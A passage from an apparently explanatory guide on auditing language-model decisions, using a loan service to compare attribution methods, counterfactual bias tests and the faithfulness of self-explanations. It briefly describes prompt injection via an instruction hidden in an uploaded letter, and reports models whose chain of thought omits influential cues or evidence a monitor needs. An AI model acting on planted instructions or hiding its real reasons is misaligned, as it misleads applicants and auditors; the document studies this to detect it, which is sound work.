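With 200 passages, *K* = 5 and 20 random orders, the search takes roughly 1,200 calls, compared with about 4,000 for Shapley values of all the passages. Most of its prompts are also shorter, because they leave out the discarded groups.

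Wang and colleagues tested the method on attacks in which someone hides an instruction in a document to make the model give a wrong answer. An applicant could attack the loan service this way by adding "approve this application" to an uploaded letter. Because the researchers had inserted the instructions, they knew which passages the method should find. The table gives results for stories averaging 18,409 words, with the same instruction inserted at five random places. Precision is the share of reported passages that contained part of the instruction, and recall is the share of all such passages that the method reported.

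| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others in place. The simplest method gives the model one passage at a time and measures how probable the wrong answer becomes. It was almost as good as TracLLM and more than a hundred times faster. It works when a single passage is enough to produce the answer.

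Testing passages one at a time fails when the answer depends on two passages together. In another experiment, one passage stated Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to reply with Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages individually had a recall of 0.14, against 0.95 for TracLLM. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, and the researchers compared the wording of replies because they had no access to the probabilities. An auditor could reasonably start with the single-passage test, which takes less computation, and move on to TracLLM's search if no single passage explains the reply.

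TracLLM's scores are good for ranking passages, but they aren't Shapley values. Its Shapley calculation averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a passage that matters only in combination with another adds nothing when it is added first. TracLLM then takes the highest score from three methods. After these two steps, the scores no longer divide an output into shares. The search could also discard a group in which one passage favours refusal and another favours approval equally strongly, since their effects may cancel.

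*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the value function so that it can calculate exact Shapley values for individual tokens in a document without testing every coalition. For each token in the document, it stores an embedding of the words that come before it. To explain a token in the reply, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the reply so far, and each one counts as a vote for the token that followed it. A coalition's value is 1 if its votes favour the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. With this rule, the time for an exact calculation grows only with the square of the number of tokens.

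The method improved token-level attribution accuracy by 11% to 23% on two benchmarks that test whether it finds the evidence for specific words in an answer. But the exact values describe the voting system, a surrogate for the language model. Under the formula, a token in the document can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the reply. This is useful for tracing a number or a name to its source, but it can't explain why the loan service wrote "refuse", because a debt ratio of 0.45 on the form could never get a positive score for that word.

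### Testing scores with irrelevant text

One way to test an attribution method is to add irrelevant text to the prompt and see whether the method gives it credit. Vitale and colleagues inserted nonsense sentences, such as one about zebras navigating caves, into requests for code and into code that a model had to summarise. They kept only cases where the model's output did not change, then measured the share of the attribution that went to the inserted sentence.

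For code written by GPT-4.1 nano, the nonsense sentence received on average 2.9% of the attribution from FeatureSHAP, 10.2% from TokenSHAP and 18.0% from random scores. FeatureSHAP gave it less attribution than TokenSHAP did for all four models and both tasks, which is good evidence that segments produce less noise than tokens. The test is slightly imperfect because it established only that the sentence made no difference to the output when the rest of the prompt was present. The sentence might still affect the output when other segments are missing, in which case a small score would be correct.

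A harder version of the test used a segment from another programming task instead of nonsense. The researchers also asked a language model, GPT-5 mini, to read the request and the resulting code and guess how much each segment had contributed. For GPT-4.1 nano's code, GPT-5 mini assigned the irrelevant segment 1.4% of the attribution and FeatureSHAP assigned it 2.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 mini never ran any altered prompts, so it had no evidence about how GPT-4.1 nano behaved, but it could give the segment a low score by recognizing that it didn't belong. A method can therefore pass this test by giving plausible scores, without measuring what the model depends on.

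### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, of whom 26 were doctoral or master's students and seven worked in industry. Each participant looked at six examples of FeatureSHAP's output. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, though one example had a median faithfulness rating of 3.

The usefulness ratings are more informative than the faithfulness ratings, since users are well placed to say whether highlighting helped them. For faithfulness, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important ones behind the model's output. They could see the input and output but not how the model responded to altered inputs, so they could only compare the scores with their own judgement, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

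Chen and Guo treat agreement with experts more formally. They state what a financial expert would expect from attributions as axioms and ask whether Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy them. One axiom requires that a word's score not be negative if the word raises the model's output, compared with its baseline, in every context. Another requires that if one word always raises the output at least as much as another in the same position, its score is at least as high.

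They prove that Shapley values satisfy both axioms. The first holds because a Shapley value is a weighted average of the changes a word makes, and if none of those changes is negative, their average can't be negative.

Their example uses FinBERT, a model that scores financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A company's report of "strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94, and the neutral baseline text scores −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. "Stable" in place of "strong" gets only 0.57. An expert would expect both results.

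However, each axiom begins with a condition about how the model behaves. If a model treated "strong" as bad news, a faithful explanation would have to give the word a negative score, which wouldn't violate the theorem. The proofs show that the method doesn't distort sensible behaviour in these ways, but not that a particular model behaves sensibly. Agreement between the model's scores and an expert's expectations also can't establish that the scores are faithful.

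One of Chen and Guo's examples shows why disagreement with experts can be valuable. A model that sorts companies by industry gave a hedge fund a 64% probability of being a technology company and only 14% of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology probability, while "trading strategies" added only 0.06 to the finance probability. No expert would weigh the phrases this way, but the scores were useful because they reflected the model's mistake. A method that adjusted scores to match expert opinion would have hidden it.

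Their largest test is harder to interpret. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in company reports from 0 to 10, with each section as a player and an empty text as the baseline. They averaged the Shapley values over 30 runs and reported confidence intervals, which is a good way to handle random variation in the replies. The 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, received a rating of 10. The section on credit risks contributed 4.04 points, the one on market and liquidity risks 2.75, and the one on general risks only 0.22.

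Credit risk ranked first, and market and liquidity risk ranked second. Chen and Guo consider this reasonable. The bank failed after interest rates rose and customers rushed to withdraw deposits, which are mainly market and liquidity problems, but they justify putting credit risk first because the report also describes a volatile loan portfolio. An expert could probably have justified the reverse order just as easily.

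GPT-5.2's training data may also have included the bank's collapse. In that case, part of the rating could depend on the bank's identity rather than the risks in the report, and the Shapley values would attribute that part to whichever sections made the bank recognisable. An auditor could test this by replacing the bank's name and other identifying details with invented ones and recalculating the values.

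## Removal tests, local approximations and gradients

An auditor can often learn more by changing only one part of the input and comparing the two outputs than by computing a Shapley value.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of part *i* is the output for the full input minus the output with that part removed:

score of *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

On the loan form, removing a field means replacing its value with the reference applicant's. The scores were 0.30 for income, 0.40 for debt and 0.10 for postcode.

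They add up to 0.80 rather than 0.60 because of effects that the fields produce together. Starting from the reference applicant, income alone adds 0.10 and debt alone adds 0.20, but the two together add 0.50. The extra 0.20 disappears whichever of the two the auditor replaces, so both scores include it. Over the whole table, the separate effects of the fields come to 0.30. Pairs of fields add another 0.40, which leave-one-out counts twice, and the combination of all three takes away 0.10, which it counts three times:

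0.30 + 2 × 0.40 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.80

This is a problem only if someone reads the scores as shares of a total. If an applicant asks what would have happened with the other postcode, the leave-one-out score gives the answer.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging other attribution methods, because it depends only on how a model responds and not on how its calculations are arranged. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) applies leave-one-out to retrieved documents. The most important document is the one whose removal most changes the probability of the answer "yes". An auditor could use the same method to find which page of a lender's policy manual led to a refusal.

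Leave-one-out fails when parts can substitute for each other, like the two unpaid debts that were each enough for a refusal, so the auditor has to remove them together. Removal can also create unnatural inputs, such as a form with a blank income line. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness only for alterations that a model's training has prepared it for. Swapping in another realistic value is usually safer than removing one.

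Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They average the probability of the reply over every token that could stand in the same place, weighting each token by how probable the model makes it given the rest of the prompt:

score of *i* = log [ P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with token *i* unknown) ]

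Suppose a form names one of three districts. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the corresponding probabilities of refusal are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The weighted average is 0.73, so an applicant from the first district gets a score of log(0.80 / 0.73), or about 0.09. The calculation requires token probabilities, which many services don't provide. The weights can also make a proxy hard to detect. If the model strongly associates low incomes with the first district, that district gets nearly all the weight for a low-income applicant, and the score shrinks towards zero even if the district affects the decision.

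### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

When a service's replies vary at random, comparing one reply before a change with one after it can't separate the effect of the change from chance. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), the method introduced in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compares two sets of replies instead. For each word in the prompt, the auditor would:

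1. Find a few close substitutes, or nearest neighbours. The researchers had GPT-4 supply synonyms, such as "alleged", "charged" and "indicted" for "accused".
2. Collect 40 replies to the original prompt and 40 to the prompt with one substitute.
3. Turn each reply into an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings are close together.
4. Compare the distances between replies to different prompts with the distances between replies to the same prompt.
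5. Shuffle the 80 replies into two random groups of 40 and repeat the comparison, 500 times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones.
6. Do the same for the other substitutes and average the results.

Step 4 uses a measure called energy distance:

*E* = 2*A* − *B* − *C*

Here *A* is the average distance between a reply to the original prompt and a reply to the altered one, *B* is the average distance within the original set and *C* is the average within the altered set. Suppose the distance between two replies is 1 if one is a refusal and the other an approval, and 0 otherwise. If the service refuses the original prompt 80% of the time and the altered one 70% of the time, *A* is 0.38, *B* is 0.32 and *C* is 0.42, so *E* is 0.02. If it refuses both 80% of the time, all three averages are 0.32 and *E* is 0, even though individual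 replies vary.

Forty replies would usually be too few to detect that ten-point change. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 290 replies per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

The researchers illustrate DBSA with two requests for legal advice. In one, the alleged crime had the most influence on the answer. In the other, the answer was sensitive to the person's name, which should be irrelevant. They suggest that this sensitivity could prompt further investigation. It supports little more than that, because a reply that repeats the new name has a different embedding even if the advice is the same. The auditor would need to read the replies to see whether the advice changed.

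In their other experiments, word rankings were consistent across three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings, and the results became steadier with more replies per prompt. Different language models produced very different rankings, with a correlation of 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and at most 0.44 between any two of the seven models. The researchers conclude that DBSA detects real differences between models, but noise could also lower these correlations. In their medical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and the order of words with negligible effects is mostly chance. They had no model with known dependences to test the method on.

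An auditor should change two things before using DBSA on the loan service. Averaging p-values can hide a real effect (0.001, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.37), so the auditor should report each substitute separately and correct for the number of tests. Close substitutes are also the wrong choice for a postcode, because a neighbouring postcode may leave the decision unchanged even if one across the city would change it.

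### Counterfactual pairs

An auditor who suspects a particular factor can test it directly with counterfactual pairs, two versions of a case that differ only in that factor. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with résumés, changing the name to one typical of Black or White applicants, or of men or women. They tested 14 language models for racial bias, with 24,024 paired job postings per model. The direction of the bias depended on the model, so an audit of one model doesn't reliably predict the bias of another. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded names, while models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female-coded ones.

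The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues found that three of its four models refused the minority-area version of an application significantly more often than the White-area version. The gap was largest for Hispanic areas in New York, with Llama 3.1 8B refusing 54.7% of minority-area versions and 34.0% of White-area versions. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons, which an audit that compared only decisions would have missed. When it refused both versions of an application from those New York areas, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones.

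The researchers also used the pairs to test whether telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood would reduce the gap. The instruction cut the average gap for Llama 3.1 8B from 12.0 to 5.6 points but increased it for Qwen2.5 7B from 4.1 to 4.6. The applications contained no credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a complete form. The prompts also didn't use the format each model was trained on, which could have changed how the models responded to the instruction.

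Some of the difference within a pair may have nothing to do with the protected attribute, because any change of wording can alter a reply. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined 70 scenarios that state a person's age, race or gender directly. On a Llama 3.1 model, changing these details had an effect statistically indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase of similar size. Comparing against paraphrases is a valuable control, but with only 70 scenarios per comparison, a small bias could go undetected.

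The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, changing the postcode turns 100 approvals into refusals, while a paraphrase turns 50 approvals into refusals and 50 refusals into approvals. Both change 100 decisions, but only the postcode puts a group at a disadvantage. McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues used, detects the difference. If *b* pairs change in one direction and *c* in the other, it calculates:

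(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The postcode scores 100 and the paraphrase scores 0.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different, even though their income and address might then differ too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a system's own use of protected proxies changed a particular decision. An auditor can answer this by querying the system, without a theory of how ethnicity affects income.

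### LIME: a linear model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) combines many removals into one set of scores. It fits a surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single input:

1. Make altered copies of the input by removing or changing parts at random.
2. Record the model's output for each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

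The fit chooses the scores φ that minimise:

Σ *w*(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − (φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ) ]²

The sum runs over the copies, *w*(*z*) is a copy's weight, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps part *i* and 0 if not. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of sum, with weights that produce Shapley values.

The choice of weights determines what the scores measure. If the eight versions of the loan form count equally, income gets 0.225, debt 0.325 and postcode 0.075. If the weight halves with each replaced field, the scores are 0.26, 0.36 and 0.09. As the weighting favours versions with fewer replaced fields more strongly, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10.

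A linear model, like the SHAP sum, can't represent effects that parts have only in combination. The version with equal weights still accounts for 96% of the variation in the eight probabilities.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, measured how much of the variation in two open models' performance a linear fit leaves unexplained. They built 8,192 prompts by placing one of seven instructions, or none, and any selection from ten worked examples, five of which were wrong, before the problem "3+2=". Adding up the separate effects of these parts explained 72% of the variation for Mistral 7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Performance was calculated from token probabilities rather than randomly sampled replies, so most of the remaining variation must come from combinations of parts. Their method can add terms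 for pairs of parts. An auditor who uses LIME without such terms should at least report how much of the variation LIME's scores explain.

Altering inputs at random often makes them unrealistic. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) ran LIME on census records and found that an anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of the altered records, compared with 10.1% of held-out real records. Sampling the fields jointly, which keeps realistic combinations together, reduced the surrogate's average squared error from 0.0172 to 0.0064. The two samplers also differed in other ways, so realism may not explain all of the improvement.

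Masking a word can destroy the meaning of a sentence. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model write fluent alternatives, and reports more stable and plausible explanations. Instability is a known weakness of LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that small changes in the sampling can alter an explanation considerably. An auditor can check for this by running LIME several times on the same case.

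### A sentence-level surrogate

LIME fits a new surrogate for every input. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train a surrogate once and reuse it. They collect prompts and replies from the target model and train a network to give real pairs a low score, called energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that account for a given reply sentence. Its training rewards low energy between the selected sentences and the reply sentence, rewards high energy between the rest of the prompt and the reply sentence, and penalizes selecting too much of the prompt.

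The researchers tested the method on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They ran each model again with only the selected facts, then with all the other facts, and used a separate program to judge whether the new texts supported the chosen sentence. The faithfulness gap is the first result minus the second.

| Method of selecting facts | Gap for Llama 3.1 8B | Gap for Gemma 2 9B |
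|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to text-only replies | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own selection | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The surrogate clearly beat random selection but did slightly worse than LIME on both models, and Gemma's own selection was better than either. The size of these differences depends heavily on the measure. When the researchers compared the sentences' embeddings instead, LIME's gap was about 0.30 on both models and the surrogate's was 0.02. A method may also score well by selecting more text, since more information in the altered input can by itself improve a faithfulness score (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, 2026).

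LIME made 1,000 calls for each prompt, while the surrogate needed 20,000 for training and none afterwards, so the surrogate requires fewer in total after 20 prompts. However, it describes the service as it was during training, so a new system prompt could make it wrong without any warning. Like a fuzzy surrogate, it can also confuse the effect of a postcode with the effect of the incomes that usually go with it.

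### Gradients

With white-box access, an auditor can compute scores from gradients without altering the text. The gradient-times-input method multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

score of token *i* = Σ_d *x*_id × ∂*f* / ∂*x*_id

Here *x*_id is the *d*th number in the token's embedding, and *f* might be the logit of the word "refuse". One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for every token, however long the prompt.

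The main weakness of gradients is saturation, where the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's probability of refusal is twice the debt ratio, up to a maximum of 0.80. At a ratio of 0.5, a small change in the ratio doesn't affect the probability, so the gradient is zero and debt gets a score of zero. But with no debt the probability would fall from 0.80 to zero, so debt is the entire reason for the refusal.

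Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the input:

score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

With a baseline of no debt, the gradient is 2 for the first 80% of the line and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.6. The score is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80, the full difference between the two outputs. With a baseline ratio of 0.45, the gradient is zero along the whole line, so the score is also zero.

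The baseline is even harder to choose for text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a teaching page on attribution, lists zeros, padding tokens and average embeddings as options. According to the page, the choice can change the scores dramatically, and the computation takes about 50 to 300 passes. Points along the line may not correspond to any word, although a 2024 variant follows a path closer to real words. The impossibility theorem for Shapley values also covers integrated gradients.

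Test results are mixed on how well gradients predict the effects of edits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens in prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, and integrated gradients distinguished important from unimportant tokens better than gradient times input did in all three tasks. A study by You and colleagues found almost no correlation between integrated gradients and leave-one-out in BERT, an older model that classifies text but doesn't write replies. A low correlation is unsurprising because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, while an auditor replaces a whole word.

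One useful check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the scores. If the new scores look much the same as the old ones, the scores can't reflect anything the model has learned. In the 2018 study that Bau Lab describes, plain gradients and integrated gradients passed this check, but the popular guided backpropagation method did not.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the output itself. Researchers proposed it for image networks in 2015 and later extended it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Each unit passes its relevance *R* to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

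*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a unit with a relevance of 10, they receive relevances of 6 and 4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and a single backward pass computes all the relevances.

There is no obvious way to divide a product among its factors. A common rule splits the credit for each multiplication equally between the two factors. You et al. apply this rule to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always give the same output, but their explanations differ. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

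Attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens, involves repeated multiplication in transformers. You et al. compared two versions of relevance propagation on BERT: AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the attention weights, and CP-LRP, which skips them. The table's deletion score measures how well a method separates important from unimportant words when the researchers remove them one at a time; higher is better.

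| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short texts | Correlation, film reviews | Deletion score, short texts | Deletion score, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Skipping the attention weights brought the scores closer to leave-one-out, at least on the short texts. But on the film reviews, both versions had much better deletion scores than leave-one-out. A long review probably expresses the same opinion several times, so removing one word reveals little. Leave-one-out is the right reference for the effect of a single change, but not for finding all the text that supports an answer.

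### Attention weights

Attention weights can mislead as explanations of which words a network used, though they need no extra computation. For each token, attention takes a weighted average of values computed from the other tokens, so a high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the result is 0.5, all of it from the second token. After several layers, each position also mixes information from many tokens, so a weight on one position no longer refers to one word.

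Attention rollout is meant to correct for the mixing by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. It still leaves out the values and the other parts of the network, which may be why it barely correlated with leave-one-out in BERT.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that altering attention often had little effect on a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this didn't rule out every use of attention as an explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that these studies mostly concerned classifiers rather than models that generate text. Large networks have many attention heads, each with its own weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers removed heads and found that those with the highest average weights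 were not necessarily the most important.

Attention sometimes scores higher than gradients. In *ICE* (2026), attention scored 82.7% for faithfulness and gradients scored 80.4% with a Qwen model in German, but with another model in French, attention scored 59.6% and gradients 73.4%. The results also depended on how the test altered the text. An auditor could use attention to find words worth testing, but would need to change those words to confirm their effect.

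### Access, calls and typical failures

The table is based on one reply per call, except for DBSA. If replies vary at random, the other black-box tests also need repeated calls. A forward pass takes about as much computation as processing the prompt once.

| Method | Access | Calls or passes for *n* parts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Black-box | *n* + 1 calls | Misses parts that can replace each other; unnatural inputs |
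| DBSA | Black-box, plus an embedding model | 40 × (1 + 3*n*) calls with three substitutes per word | Substitutes too similar to reveal an effect |
| Counterfactual pairs | Black-box | 2 calls per case | Mistakes the effect of wording for bias |
| LIME | Black-box | Often hundreds of calls; 1,000 in the test above | Unnatural inputs; unstable scores |
| Trained surrogate | Black-box | 20,000 calls in the test above, then none | Outdated after a change to the service |
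| Gradient times input | White-box | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Saturation |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | About 50 to 300 passes | Dependence on the baseline |
| Relevance propagation | White-box | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Dependence on the order of calculation |
| Attention weights | White-box | 1 forward pass | High weights on parts with little effect |

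## Explanations that a language model gives of itself

The sentence of reasons that the loan service writes takes much less computation to produce than a set of attributions. Many current models also write a chain of thought before they answer. Anyone can read these texts, and producing them takes at most one extra call to the model. But the model generates them token by token like any other reply, so they may not match what determined the answer.

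### Why a stated reason can be wrong

A model that writes "Refuse, because the debts are too high" might have written the same sentence if the postcode had caused the refusal, because the word "Refuse" already makes a reason like debt likely. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how hidden tendencies from a model's training can influence both the decision and the explanation, so that the explanation sounds plausible but leaves out the real cause.

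A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful, because the model uses it as input when computing its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can still mislead, each of which needs its own test.

| How the reasoning can mislead | Test |
|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that the model had already reached from the prompt | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
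| Writing it gives the network room to calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Alter the reasoning, and check whether the answers get worse as expected |
| Its exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword it without changing the meaning, and check whether the answers get worse |

Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about their models and found that none of the three companies reports a full set of such tests.

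OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of reasoning unrelated to the answer. The testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. When its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

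OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to complete a task. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when a model can't solve the problem without it. A model probably doesn't need written reasoning to make a recommendation from three fields on a form.

### Changing a factor and reading the explanation

In the usual test, the auditor creates a counterfactual pair by changing only the postcode, sees whether the decision changes, and then checks whether the explanation cites the postcode. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* counts an explanation as faithful if it cites the postcode when the change altered the decision and leaves it out when the change had no effect.

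A single pair isn't enough to test a service whose replies vary at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, like answers, can vary between runs, so the auditor has to compare rates for both. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, so the auditor should use the live service's prompt.

Another test is to ask the service what change would have reversed its decision, and then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to ten open-weight models on two tasks, classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measures whether the proposed edit reverses the model's own answer and how close the edited text stays to the original. Both would matter to a refused applicant. Following advice to clear every debt might well lead to approval, but the advice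 would be poor if paying off half of them were enough.

It can be hard to tell whether an explanation names a factor as a cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a chain of thought may mention a cue only in a final check, even though the cue did not influence the reasoning, so searching the text for the cue can mislead. A cue can also have an effect without appearing in the text. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers hints whose subtle bias builds up mostly without being mentioned. The postcode on the loan form, for example, could make each sentence about the applicant's finances a little harsher. To look for such a bias, investigators can restart the reasoning many times from different points and see where the answers begin to shift.

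### How often reasoning models mention a cue

Most measurements use multiple-choice questions. Researchers add a hint that points to one option, keep the cases where the model switches to that option, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues measured 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 probably differ because the teams used different hints and judged the text differently.

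Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

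A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. The difference could also arise because the final answers were shorter and the questions did not ask for a list of influences. Either way, a letter to an applicant is more likely than the reasoning behind it to omit a factor, so an auditor should ask for both.

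Deployed models often receive information through documents or tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's preferences. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated the preference directly or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

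When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to state a decision to do so if the evidence came from a tool rather than a message, or if the model had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The loan service may have the same problem, because its software might add bank letters and a policy manual in much the same way as a tool adds evidence.

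An instruction in the system prompt may not solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, which narrowed the gap in unstated influence between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was partly or entirely because the user's message had more unstated influence, which doesn't help an auditor.

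Newer models don't always do better. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently of the opinion. However, its final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

### The case for self-explanations

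Hint tests look for failures, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that those failures disappear as models improve. Its own test measures how much an explanation helps observers predict the model's answers to similar cases:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removes 30% of their errors.

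The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, from subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Most cases consist of a list of facts and a yes-or-no decision, like a loan form. The observers were other language models, and every model's explanations helped them, with gains from 11% to 37%. These explanations also helped more than ones that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a self-explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider can't work out from the answer.

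But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Misleading explanations don't seem to come mainly from concealed social bias. In the income questions, they were about 1.4 times as likely when the two cases differed in education, but no more likely when the cases differed in sex or race. Models may just be bad at describing how they weigh the most relevant facts.

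These results support using self-explanations as an easy first step, since they are right often enough to suggest which factors to test. But they can't settle a complaint, because the explanation in the applicant's letter may be misleading. Researchers can also train a model to explain itself falsely, as they did for the Pando benchmark.

### Asking for a score for each factor

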